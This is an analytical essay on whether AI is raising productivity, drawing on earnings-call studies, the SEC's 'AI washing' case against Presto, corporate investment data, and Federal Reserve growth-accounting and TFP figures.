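Executives' pay often depends on the share price, which gives them another reason to sound hopeful about AI in front of investors. The legal safe harbor also protects them better when they predict a gain than when they report one.

### What the law protects

Congress created the safe harbor in 1995. Under the U.S. Code, investors who sue a company cannot hold it liable for a written or spoken forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results turn out differently. Rosen (2007) explains in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that the company is also protected if the statement was immaterial, or if the investors cannot establish that the defendants knew it was false. According to FindLaw, a federal judge in California ruled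 in *Wenger v. Lumisys* that a warning given at any point in a conference call covers every forward-looking statement made on the call.

The safe harbor for forward-looking statements may be part of the reason why about 95% of AI-related productivity sentences concern the future. If an insurer's finance chief says that an AI assistant "should cut handling costs by 10% next year", the safe harbor covers the sentence as long as it comes with the usual warnings. It doesn't cover "the assistant cut handling costs by 10% last year", because that is a claim about the past that someone could check. A careful lawyer would prefer the forecast, even if the insurer had probably made the gain but could not document it. The law can't be the whole reason, because it protects forecasts on any subject, and executives talk about the future much less when they discuss productivity without AI.

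The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so regulators can still act against false forecasts. They have also begun to pursue "AI washing", which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes as exaggerating or distorting what a company's AI can do. On 14 January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settled charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company whose shares traded on Nasdaq until September 2024. The SEC found that Presto had made misleading claims in official filings and public statements about Presto Voice, its AI product for taking drive-through orders. Presto did not disclose that, for a time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit it had installed. The misleading claims ran from November 2021 to May 2023, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025),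 a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The Presto case shows that a listed company can mislead investors about AI, in filings as well as in speech. But the case concerned a product and facts that were already settled when the company spoke. Most of the sentences in the St. Louis Fed study are forecasts of a company's own efficiency, and proving that a forecast was dishonest when it was made is much harder. So the lack of a well-known case over such forecasts is only weak evidence that executives believe them.

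### Few companies give a number

Companies have an obvious motive to announce gains they have measured from AI, yet in Goldman Sachs' counts, only about one in ten S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect in a specific use, or roughly a fifth of those that linked AI to productivity. On calls about the fourth quarter of 2025, only 1%, or about five companies, quantified its effect on earnings, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*. The share was 2% on the second-quarter calls of 2026, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*.

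The companies that did give figures reported large gains, with a median of around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. This median is not an estimate of AI's effect on a typical company, because a firm whose pilot project failed is unlikely to volunteer the result, and the 30% applies to particular tasks. Suppose customer support makes up 5% of the insurer's costs. If each support worker handles 30% more queries, the insurer needs about 23% fewer working hours for the same number of queries, which would save a little over 1% of its total costs. That saving would be hard to distinguish in a quarter's accounts from changes in premiums, claims and interest rates. This difficulty may be why so few companies quantify AI's effect on earnings, and it means that their silence does not rule out modest gains.

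Goldman also found that median earnings growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 17% for the companies that gave figures and 14% for those that did not, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings*. Goldman called the difference small and statistically insignificant. Only about 55 companies gave figures, so even a real three-point advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single quarter. The comparison does not support the idea that AI is transforming these companies' profits, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

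### The first look at spending

Spending is a tougher test of sincerity than talk, because a company that buys servers gives up money it could have used elsewhere. Kalyani and Ozkan, who also co-wrote the St. Louis study, had already tried this test with colleagues in *AI Hype or Reality?* (October 2024). They asked whether the surge of AI talk after ChatGPT's release reflected real changes at firms or was "merely 'cheap talk'". They compared firms' discussions of AI on earnings calls with the investment those firms reported in their annual filings, and found that capital spending and research spending did not appear to have risen in step with the talk.

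The post appeared in October 2024, when the latest annual filings for most companies covered 2023. Firms that had begun to discuss generative AI early that year had had little time by December to approve a large project, let alone pay for it.

Kalyani and Li returned to the question in May 2026, using quarterly data through the third quarter of 2025, and found a large difference in investment between firms that were positive about AI and other firms. Like the earlier study, the later one found that AI-positive firms had slower investment growth than other firms in 2023. They pulled ahead afterward, and their research spending began to outpace that of other firms in the first quarter of 2024. The two studies' results probably differ more because firms' spending changed than because the method did.

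### How Kalyani and Li identified AI-positive firms

Kalyani and Li's score is the number of positive words minus negative words in a call's AI sentences, divided by all the sentences in the call, so it depends on how much a firm talks about AI as well as on its tone. Suppose an insurer and a chipmaker each hold a call of 400 sentences. The insurer mentions AI a few times, using five positive words and one negative word, so it scores (5 − 1) / 400, or 0.01. The chipmaker spends much of its call on AI, using 60 positive words and 40 negative ones, so it scores (60 − 40) / 400, or 0.05. That is five times the insurer's score, although the chipmaker's tone is far more mixed. The score captures how important AI is to a firm, as Kalyani and Li intended, but it also favors companies that sell AI or the equipment behind it, because AI is their business and fills their calls.

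A firm counts as AI-positive in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the 2012–2025 average. Because the threshold is the same in every quarter, the number of firms above it can grow as AI talk spreads. Almost no firms passed it in 2016, and nearly 25% did by the third quarter of 2025. AI talk was rare in the early years, which pulls the average down, so a firm could pass the threshold in 2025 without being unusually enthusiastic for that year.

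Kalyani and Li then compared each group's total investment with its total in the same quarter a year earlier. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive firms grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than that of the other firms. All the growth in public firms' capital spending since the start of 2024 came from the AI-positive group, while the other firms' combined spending shrank slightly. Public companies make about 60% of US business investment outside housing, so the pattern matters for the whole economy.

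### Whose spending grew

The 25-point gap compares total dollars, and a few companies spend most of them. If one firm raises its investment from $80 billion to $120 billion while 99 others keep theirs at a combined $20 billion, the group's investment grows 40% even though only one firm invested more.

The actual figures are close to this example. AI-positive firms added 11 percentage points to the growth of capital spending in 2025, and those in the top 1% of all public firms by assets supplied 10 of the 11. These largest firms also supplied seven of the eight points that AI-positive firms added to the growth of research and development spending. If the sample had 4,000 public firms, about 1,000 would have been AI-positive, and at least 960 of those would together have supplied the one remaining point of capital spending growth.

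Kalyani and Li conclude that many AI-positive firms did not increase their investment significantly. That is probably right, but the smaller AI-positive firms could have added one percentage point to public firms' total investment growth while increasing their own investment by much more than 1%. If they made a tenth of all public firms' investment, their spending would have had to grow by about 10% to add that point. An average that weighted every firm equally would show more clearly whether the typical AI-positive firm was investing more.

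Most of the large firms' contribution came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. These companies build the data centers that run AI, and the first three rent computing capacity to other businesses. Alphabet spent $24 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2025, most of it on technical infrastructure. About 60% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Amazon spent $34.2 billion. Both companies told investors that they were responding to customer demand for AI and cloud services.

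So these companies' spending does match their executives' words, but the matching words are about selling AI. Amazon may build a data center because it expects insurers to rent it. That spending is good evidence that Amazon expects customers to pay, but little evidence that an insurer will then settle claims any faster. The St. Louis Fed post cites Kalyani and Li to support the claim that some firms are making "the investments needed to realize" the productivity gains they describe. That is loosely true, since no insurer can use AI without somebody's servers. But the company doing most of the investing is usually not the one hoping to become more efficient.

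The four companies also use AI themselves. Meta's annual report, for instance, describes using it to rank content, help advertisers and make its own product development more efficient. Some of their investment could therefore be for gains they expect in their own operations, but the totals do not separate this spending from the rest.

By late May 2026, analysts expected the largest cloud and technology companies to invest $754 billion that year, up 83% from 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb as Earnings Growth Powers Stocks* (2026). Ben Snider, the bank's chief US equity strategist, wrote that adequate returns on this spending will ultimately depend on whether business customers gain enough productivity to justify what they pay for AI. Kalyani and Li expect that if the gains are disappointing, a small set of large firms will bear most of the cost of the unused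 infrastructure.

### What AI's customers spend

An insurer can adopt AI widely without changing its capital spending. If it pays a monthly fee for a claims assistant, the fee counts as an operating expense, like electricity. So if capital spending at ordinary companies did not rise, that is weak evidence that they aren't using AI. This also weakens the "cheap talk" reading of the October 2024 result.

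Data on AI fees suggest that most companies still spend little, though the amounts are rising fast. At the median company in an index by the payments firm Ramp, spending on AI rose from $5 per employee a month in January 2026 to $12 in July. Among the top tenth of spenders, it rose from $240 to $650. Goldman estimated that S&P 500 companies spent less than 0.5% of their revenue on running AI models. Roughly two-thirds of companies in a Goldman survey paid for AI by moving money from existing budgets, most often from software and labor. An insurer that cancels an old claims program to pay for an AI assistant, for example, has changed how it works, but its total spending may stay the same.

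On an earnings call, a company at the median, paying $12 per employee a month, and one in the top tenth, paying $650, can both say that they are "using AI tools" and expect efficiencies. Only the second is spending enough to make a large gain plausible.

Hiring is another check on what companies say. Goldman found that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings by 12% over the year to early 2026, compared with 8% for all companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) starts from share prices and AI usage rather than executives' words. It measures how closely each company's share price moved with the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models.

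Managers were 1.46 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents on an earnings call in the next six months where the link with the share price was one standard deviation stronger, and growth in job advertisements over the same period was 2.11% lower. Talk about AI agents therefore follows something that investors had already noticed and that also shows up in hiring. But a company can advertise fewer jobs because it has become more productive, because it hopes to, or because its business is weakening. Borri and colleagues control for industry and company characteristics, which makes the last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

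### An index of AI research talk

To find out whether companies that talk about AI become more productive, researchers need to link the talk to later results. Soto (2025) did this in *Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper covering 4,589 firms. The paper tries to separate serious discussion of AI from buzzwords.

Soto first collected the abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers from each year. A language model turned every abstract, and every response on an earnings call, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Soto then compared each response with the average of the abstracts from the previous three years and took the average over the call:

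index = (1/*R*) · Σ cos(*t*ᵣ, *a*)

In this formula, *R* is the number of responses in the call, *t*ᵣ is the list of numbers for one response, and *a* is the average list for the research papers. The cosine is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. A manager who explains how the company trains a language model scores high, while one who says AI is "exciting" scores low.

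A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a share price gain of about 0.24% on the first day after the call, beyond what general market movements would predict. The effect had faded by 60 days. Firms with a higher index also had faster growth in Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets, for up to two years. The number of times a company used the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" predicted neither result. Investors evidently responded to what a company said about AI rather than how often it used the term, which is a reason for caution about any study that counts mentions.

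Annual growth in capital spending was also about 1% higher from the quarter after a one-standard-deviation increase in the index, and the effect lasted for about a year. This is much smaller than Kalyani and Li's 25 points, but the two figures measure different things. Soto's regression gives each firm equal weight, so Amazon counts no more than a small software company, whereas the largest spenders dominate Kalyani and Li's totals. Soto also found this link in data ending in 2015 and in data ending in 2020, so the link predates ChatGPT.

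Soto found no significant effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, in the same year or in later years. The number of employees did not change significantly either. Soto suggests that productivity gains come only after firms have had time to reorganize, but couldn't test this for generative AI. The data end in 2024, so any result for the third year after a call must come from calls held by about 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

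The index also measures closeness to computer science research, which is different from using AI at work. High scorers include Cerence, which makes AI software for cars, and the chipmaker Nvidia. An insurer that installed an effective AI assistant and described it in plain language would score low. If the biggest gains go to firms like this, Soto's index would largely miss those gains.

Soto cites earlier research by Babina and colleagues that reached a similar result on productivity using a different source. They measured firms' AI investment between 2010 and 2018 from résumés and job advertisements. Firms that invested more had faster growth in sales and employment, but no significant change in sales per worker.

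### Large companies' filings and their results

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured adoption instead of talk. They used annual reports because the law forbids materially misleading statements in them. They extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI from the reports of 510 companies for 2016 to 2025, and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score each company for each year from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded in the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they were using AI in production and expected financial results from it. Technology companies made up two-thirds of these top scorers.

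The scores agree well with other measures of AI use across industries, but they can be wrong for individual companies. Apple scored 1 in every year, even though Kalyani and Li name it among the AI-positive firms of 2025. Apple sells products that use AI, so the score probably reflects how little Apple writes about AI in its annual report. Companies can also mislead investors in official filings, as the Presto case shows.

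Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself at different levels of adoption, adjusting for changes that affected all companies in the same year. The table gives their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, relative to years when the company showed no current use of AI.

| Stage of AI adoption | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 1.7 points lower (not significant) | 4% lower (significant) |
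| Pilot | 2.7 points lower (significant) | 4% lower (significant) |
| Used in production | 2.4 points higher (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |
| Deep integration | 12.6 points higher (significant) | no difference |

Profit margins dip in the early stages of AI adoption and rise at the end, a pattern economists call a J-curve. One explanation is that companies pay for data systems and retraining before they get the benefit. Revenue per employee has no such rise. Yu and colleagues summarize this as no significant association between AI adoption and productivity, although their own estimates show significantly lower revenue per employee at companies exploring or piloting AI. They suggest that companies with less productive workers may find AI more attractive, in which case low productivity would lead to adoption rather than result from it.

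The study found no difference in revenue per employee at deeply integrated companies, but the margin of error runs from about 7% lower to about 8% higher. AI could therefore have raised revenue per employee by several percent at these companies without the study detecting it. Only 19 companies outside technology were deeply integrated, so one or two can change a result. The study at first found that deep integration went with a 23% lower Tobin's Q outside technology, but this was largely due to two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices had fallen for other reasons.

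The same problem affects the 12.6-point gain in profit margins, which is implausibly large as an effect of AI alone. The scoring guide may also have contributed to it. To score 5, a company's report must present AI as a core part of its strategy and financial performance, and a company is more likely to write that in a profitable year. Yu and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and that successful companies may simply be able to afford more AI.

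Revenue per employee is only a rough measure of productivity, both in this study and in Soto's. If an insurer hands its claims work to an outside contractor and dismisses its own handlers, its revenue per employee jumps although nobody works more efficiently. If AI instead halves the time needed for each claim, and competition forces the insurer to pass the saving on through lower premiums, its revenue per employee could stay the same or even fall. Separating these cases would require data on prices and on what each company buys from others, which neither study has.

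## What the national productivity figures show

National statistics include the data on prices and purchases that the company studies lack, and they cover far more businesses. Yet officials used them to describe productivity growth very differently in the summer of 2026. After its July meeting, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee called productivity growth "strong", as *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) noted. The St. Louis Fed post, published on July 31, opened with growth of 0.07%. The committee was presumably referring to output per hour, which had risen about 2% in a year, while the post used utilization-adjusted TFP. Both can be right, because most of what raises output per hour does not count toward adjusted TFP.

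### From output per hour to TFP

Economists connect the two measures through growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into its sources:

growth in output per hour = capital share × growth in capital per quality-adjusted hour + growth in labor quality + TFP growth

The capital share is the part of business income that goes to the owners of equipment, software and buildings instead of to workers. Labor quality rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced, because an hour from a master baker counts for more than an hour from a trainee. The San Francisco Fed also adjusts capital for changes in the mix of computers, other equipment, buildings and inventories.

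In the bakery, the oven cost $200 of the $1,000 a day, so the capital share was 20%. A second oven doubled the capital for each hour of work, and 20% × 100% accounts for the whole 20% rise in loaves per hour. Nothing is left over for TFP. (Strictly, the formula holds only for small changes, but here it agrees with the earlier comparison of costs.)

TFP is what remains after the other terms, so mistakes and delays in measuring those terms end up in TFP too. Suppose a cloud company fills a data center with servers that its customers will not use until next year. The servers count as capital almost as soon as the company installs them, but they add very little to output, so measured TFP falls even though nobody has become less efficient.

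Subtracting the growth in utilization then gives the adjusted measure:

utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

### How economists estimate utilization

Official statistics don't record how fast people work, so economists have to infer it. The San Francisco Fed does this from the recorded number of hours each employee works. It follows a method that Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published in 2006, and that Fernald later turned into a quarterly series.

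Suppose the bakery has a sudden rush of orders. The owner can't find and train another baker within days, so the existing bakers stay longer. They probably also work faster, and the oven runs for more of the day. Statistics capture the longer hours but miss the faster pace and the busier oven. If all three tend to rise and fall together, the change in hours gives a clue to the other two:

growth in utilization = *β* × growth in hours per worker, relative to its trend

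Basu, Fernald and Kimball estimated *β* from past data for groups of industries. If *β* is 2 in an industry and average hours rise 0.5% above trend, they assume that utilization has risen 1%. For his quarterly series, Fernald applies these ratios to new data on hours and combines the industries into a national figure.

The original method, from the 2006 study, also corrected for imperfect competition and for the movement of resources between businesses. The quarterly series omits these corrections because the quarterly data are too limited. The San Francisco Fed still considers the series a better short-run guide to technological change than unadjusted TFP.

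The estimate also assumes that people behave as they did in the past, and hiring in 2026 was unusually weak. US employers added an average of only 44,300 jobs a month over the six months to July (Li, 2026, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*). If employers gave existing staff longer hours because they were reluctant to hire, rather than because demand was strong, those staff may not have worked any faster. The method would then overstate the rise in utilization and understate adjusted TFP. This is only a possibility, but it matters because utilization had a very large effect on the 2026 figures.

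### The year to mid-2026

The San Francisco Fed's update of 10 August 2026 gives growth rates for four quarters. All are annualized, so each shows how much the measure would grow in a year at the same pace. The last column is a simple average.

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.04% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
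| Utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

In the second quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at a rate of 1.20% while total factor productivity (TFP) fell at a rate of 0.34%. The difference of 1.54 percentage points came from additional capital and better labor. Utilization grew 1.85%, and subtracting that from TFP growth gives −2.19% for utilization-adjusted TFP.

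The same subtraction over the full year explains how output per hour could rise 2% while adjusted TFP fell 0.4%. Capital and labor quality contributed about 0.9 points to the growth in output per hour, and higher utilization contributed about 1.5. Most of the gap between the two measures therefore came from the estimate that workers and machines were used more intensively. Spending on data centers and other equipment explains less of the gap than the investment boom might suggest.

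Adjusted TFP growth was about −2% for two quarters in a row, but US businesses probably did not become that much less efficient. The fall more likely reflects errors in the data on output or hours, an overestimate of utilization, or new capital that was not yet fully productive. Any of these could also have lowered the 0.07% in the St. Louis post, so that number is a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity at the time.

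The 0.07% figure, for the year to the first quarter, came from the San Francisco Fed's update of 4 June. Ten days after the post came out, a new update put growth over the year to the second quarter at −0.42%. The later year drops the second quarter of 2025 and adds the second quarter of 2026, when growth was −2.19%. If the San Francisco Fed did not revise the three quarters that the two years share, growth in the dropped quarter was about −0.24%, and the change of quarter lowered the average by half a percentage point.

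The next four-quarter average will no longer include the strong third quarter of 2025. Unless revisions raise the other quarters, adjusted TFP would have to grow at a rate of more than 4% in the third quarter of 2026 for the average to be above zero. The average could therefore be negative even if productivity improved a good deal that quarter.

### The longer view since 2023

Productivity growth is steadier when measured over a longer period. Huiyu Li, who wrote the study of AI-positive firms with Kalyani, used the same San Francisco Fed data and found that output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022.

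Additional capital and higher utilization together contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly double their contribution in the earlier period. TFP, which Li adjusted for utilization, contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. The remaining 0.5 points would come from labor quality.

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point, but only about 0.2 points of that came from TFP. Capital and utilization together contributed roughly 0.6. If AI had affected the economy only by helping firms find better ways of working, it could have accounted for at most about 0.2 points of the increase, unless something else was pulling TFP down. But some of AI's benefit would be counted as capital deepening, like the bakery's second oven.

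Li's average of 0.7% annual growth since early 2023 includes the 0.42% fall in adjusted TFP over the four quarters covered by the August table. Adjusted TFP must therefore have grown about 1.2% a year until mid-2025, more than twice as fast as in 2005–2022. It then fell over the following year, even though more companies were using AI by then. The figures don't isolate AI's effect in either period.

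Klein, a financial writer, doubts that productivity growth has picked up much. By Klein's calculation, output per hour rose about 2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly faster than the trend from 2004 to 2019. Li's comparison shows a larger pickup partly because it includes the strong growth of 2023 to mid-2025 and partly because it uses a lower baseline of 1.5%. Klein concludes that the excitement about productivity is based more on expectations than on hard data, and the same can fairly be said of the earnings calls.

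### The latest labor figures and their revisions

Labor productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour, grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8% (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). The labor cost of each unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%.

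Productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The strong third quarter did little to raise the annual rate because it replaced an even stronger quarter in the calculation, the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew at a rate of 5.2%.

Some of the jump may also be temporary. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, and that the main change from the previous quarter was that businesses added more unsold goods to their inventories. Those goods count as output when a business makes them. If the bakery bakes 50 extra loaves and freezes them, its loaves per hour may rise this week. If it sells the frozen loaves next week and bakes fewer, while paying the bakers for the same hours, loaves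 per hour will fall. Inventories can't be the whole explanation, though, because productivity in manufacturing, where their effect might be clearest, grew at a rate of only 0.3%.

The 3.6% is a first estimate, and such estimates can change a good deal. Newsroom America reported growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026 in both August and September. By November, 24/7 Wall St. gave 2.1% for the same quarter, so the Bureau had apparently raised its estimate by half.

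Klein explains that revisions are so common because statisticians calculate output per hour from data on spending, incomes, prices and hours worked, all of which can contain errors and be revised. Annualizing a quarterly change also magnifies small errors. If statisticians miss 0.25% of output in one quarter, the annualized growth rate is off by a full percentage point.

In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for the six quarters from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, but left its estimate of output unchanged. Its estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 rose from between 4% and 5% to 5.2%. Together with a new figure for the fourth quarter, the revisions raised average productivity growth since the start of the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That change, which came mainly from the recount of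 hours, is as large as the whole increase in TFP growth in Li's comparison.

Different sources can also give different figures for the same quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, the San Francisco Fed's August table shows labor productivity growing at 0.08%, while Musalem quoted 0.8% in May. The San Francisco Fed's measure of output is close to the Bureau's but defined differently, and revisions between May and August could also have contributed to the gap. Over a full year, both sources show growth of around 2%.

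### Has the trend changed?

With data this noisy, a few good quarters may be luck. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, estimates the probability that the economy is in a long spell of high productivity growth. Its statistical model assumes that the economy alternates between long spells of high and low average growth. Growth in any one quarter can be far from the average for the spell, so the model uses the whole record.

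For the fourth quarter of 2025, the probability was around 57% based on labor productivity but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. Adjusted TFP fell in both of the next two quarters, which would probably lower the TFP-based estimate. Musalem's staff in St. Louis used a related model and put the probability at 25% for the first quarter of 2026, which Musalem described as much worse than a coin flip.

Abdelrahman and Foerster are still cautiously optimistic, because they find a similar gap between the two measures early in the productivity boom of the 1990s. They read the current gap as a sign that AI investment may be giving workers better tools without yet making the economy more efficient. Li's figures for the period since 2023 fit that reading, but the latest year fits it less well, because higher utilization explained more of that year's gap than capital did.

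Even a 95% probability would not mean that AI was responsible. The model uses only the rate of productivity growth, so a boom with some other cause would produce the same result.

### What caused the pickup

The timing of the recent rise in productivity growth is the main argument against attributing most of it to AI. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes this argument in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, then rose and fell sharply during the pandemic. Syverson thinks these swings were mostly a distortion in the data. When restaurants and hotels lay off staff, for example, average output per hour rises because the remaining jobs across the economy are more productive, even if no worker has become more productive. Since mid-2022, output per hour has grown about 2.2% a year.

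ChatGPT came out several months after the faster growth began, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Syverson points to another possible cause that fits the timing better. As the economy emerged from the pandemic, more people changed jobs and started businesses, and both can move workers into jobs where they produce more. Even if the pickup began for other reasons, AI could still be contributing to it now. Syverson considers AI a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

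Carollo and colleagues reach a similar judgment in their staff paper for the Federal Reserve Board. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

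Musalem thinks the most likely cause of the pickup is investment in many kinds of automation. Companies have spent heavily on it for several years because labor and other costs were rising quickly. AI is part of that investment, and he calls it a plausible contributor but probably not the only one. He expects gains from automation and capital deepening to be less persistent than gains from a lasting rise in TFP growth. This explanation fits Li's figures reasonably well, since capital and utilization contributed much more to the pickup than TFP did.

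The economist Jason Furman is somewhat more willing to see an effect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote in November that AI was beginning to raise productivity and so add a little to what the economy can supply, but called the signs "debatable and not large" and did not include them in the article's estimates. Those estimates concern demand, through which AI can also raise measured productivity without making anyone more efficient.

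Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went to imports, which do not add to US output, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The rise in share prices also encouraged people to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6%.

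Some of this extra demand must have kept existing workers and machines busier. That would raise output per hour for a while, which economists would record as higher utilization. But the extra demand is too small to explain much of the table. Furman's 0.6% built up over roughly two years, while the San Francisco Fed estimates that utilization rose 1.5% in one year. Either something else drove most of that increase or the estimate is too high.

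Others see more room for AI, though their evidence either concerns the future or comes from below the national level. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, a Richmond Fed article (Wells 2026), quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson on "the potential to have massive productivity gains". Wells contrasts his view with that of Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who argued in 2024 that it is hard to get very large economy-wide gains from the tasks AI models are meant to perform. Productivity figures could be weak today even if AI has the potential Brynjolfsson describes, so the national data do not yet settle this disagreement.

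The US national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, have no line for AI, so the bureau's working paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* estimates AI's effect indirectly. The paper finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### How large a gain the totals could hide

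A small gain from AI would be almost impossible to see in the national figures. Suppose that over three years AI had made a tenth of all work 6% more productive. The people doing that work would easily notice the change, but national productivity would be only 0.6% higher, which adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. In the August table, adjusted TFP growth swung by far more than that, from 2.35% to −2.13% in two quarters.

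A rough calculation shows how long economists would have to wait. The standard deviation of the four adjusted TFP readings is about 2.2 percentage points. If each quarter's noise is independent of the last, the standard error (the typical error in an average) is:

standard error = 2.2 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of quarters. For a single year, the standard error is 1.1 points, which is more than five times the assumed gain from AI. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error before they trust it. For a gain of 0.2 points a year, that would take more than 480 quarters, or about 120 years. For a gain of one full point a year, it would take about five years.

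Four readings are too few to measure the noise well, and errors in one quarter often reverse in the next, which would shorten the wait. But the calculation also assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and they do not. Changes in other influences could easily hide a gain of 0.2 points from AI. Adjusted TFP growth of −0.42% could combine such a gain with a loss of about 0.6 points from everything else. Output per hour could also have grown 2.1% without any contribution from AI.

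Productivity gains in one industry can also have a smaller effect on the whole economy. Musalem draws on a 1967 argument by the economist William Baumol. Suppose AI lets insurers handle twice as many claims per hour. People don't have twice as many accidents, so insurers need fewer staff, and some of those staff move to work such as nursing or hairdressing, where productivity rises more slowly. Insurance then makes up a smaller share of all work, so its rapid improvement counts for less in the national average.

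The figures are evidence against a very large effect so far. Li's average for adjusted TFP growth since early 2023 is 0.7% a year. If AI had been adding two points a year, TFP would otherwise have fallen 1.3% a year, after growing 0.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. Nothing in the explanations from Syverson, Musalem or the Board's staff suggests a fall that large. AI could still have added a few tenths of a point a year, or nothing.

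Gains of that size are more likely to show up in data on individual sectors than in national data, because AI's effects should appear first where people use it most. In October 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* reported that productivity in that sector had grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

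## Gains measured among workers, firms and industries

A productivity gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would be hard to find in national data, but the people and companies that use AI might notice it. Several groups of researchers have therefore studied the use of AI instead of talk about it on earnings calls. Some ask workers how much time AI saves them or ask executives how it has affected their companies, while others compare firms or industries that use AI to different degrees.

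### From hours saved to a gain of 1.1%

Alexander Bick, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, surveys US workers every quarter with Adam Blandin and David Deming. In November 2024 they asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. A third said an hour or less, and about a fifth said four hours or more. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) explains how the economists used these answers to estimate a productivity gain for the whole economy.

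On average, users saved 5.4% of their working hours. Someone who worked 40 hours a week saved about 2.2 hours, which means they did work that would have taken 42.2 hours without AI.

The economists then averaged over all workers, counting a saving of zero for non-users, and got 1.4% of all hours. The post puts weekly users at 21.8% of workers, and multiplying that by their 5.4% saving gives only about 1.2%. Part of the difference may be that users work longer hours than other people. The 21.8% was probably also too low. The economists later changed the order of their questions and revised the 2024 results, and *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published version of their research, gives 27% for late 2024, which would raise the 1.2% to about 1.5%.

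To convert hours into output, they put the time savings into a standard model of production, together with data on hours and hourly wages. The post does not print the equation, but a simple version would be:

growth in output = labor share × growth in effective labor

Effective labor is hours worked, adjusted for how much people get done per hour and weighted by pay. If workers receive 60% of business income and AI makes all of them 1.4% more effective, output rises by only about 0.8%, because they still share the same equipment and buildings. The economists estimated a 1.1% rise, which in this simple calculation would require effective labor to rise by about 1.8%. That is plausible if AI users earn more than average. In the 2024 surveys, people with a college degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI at work.

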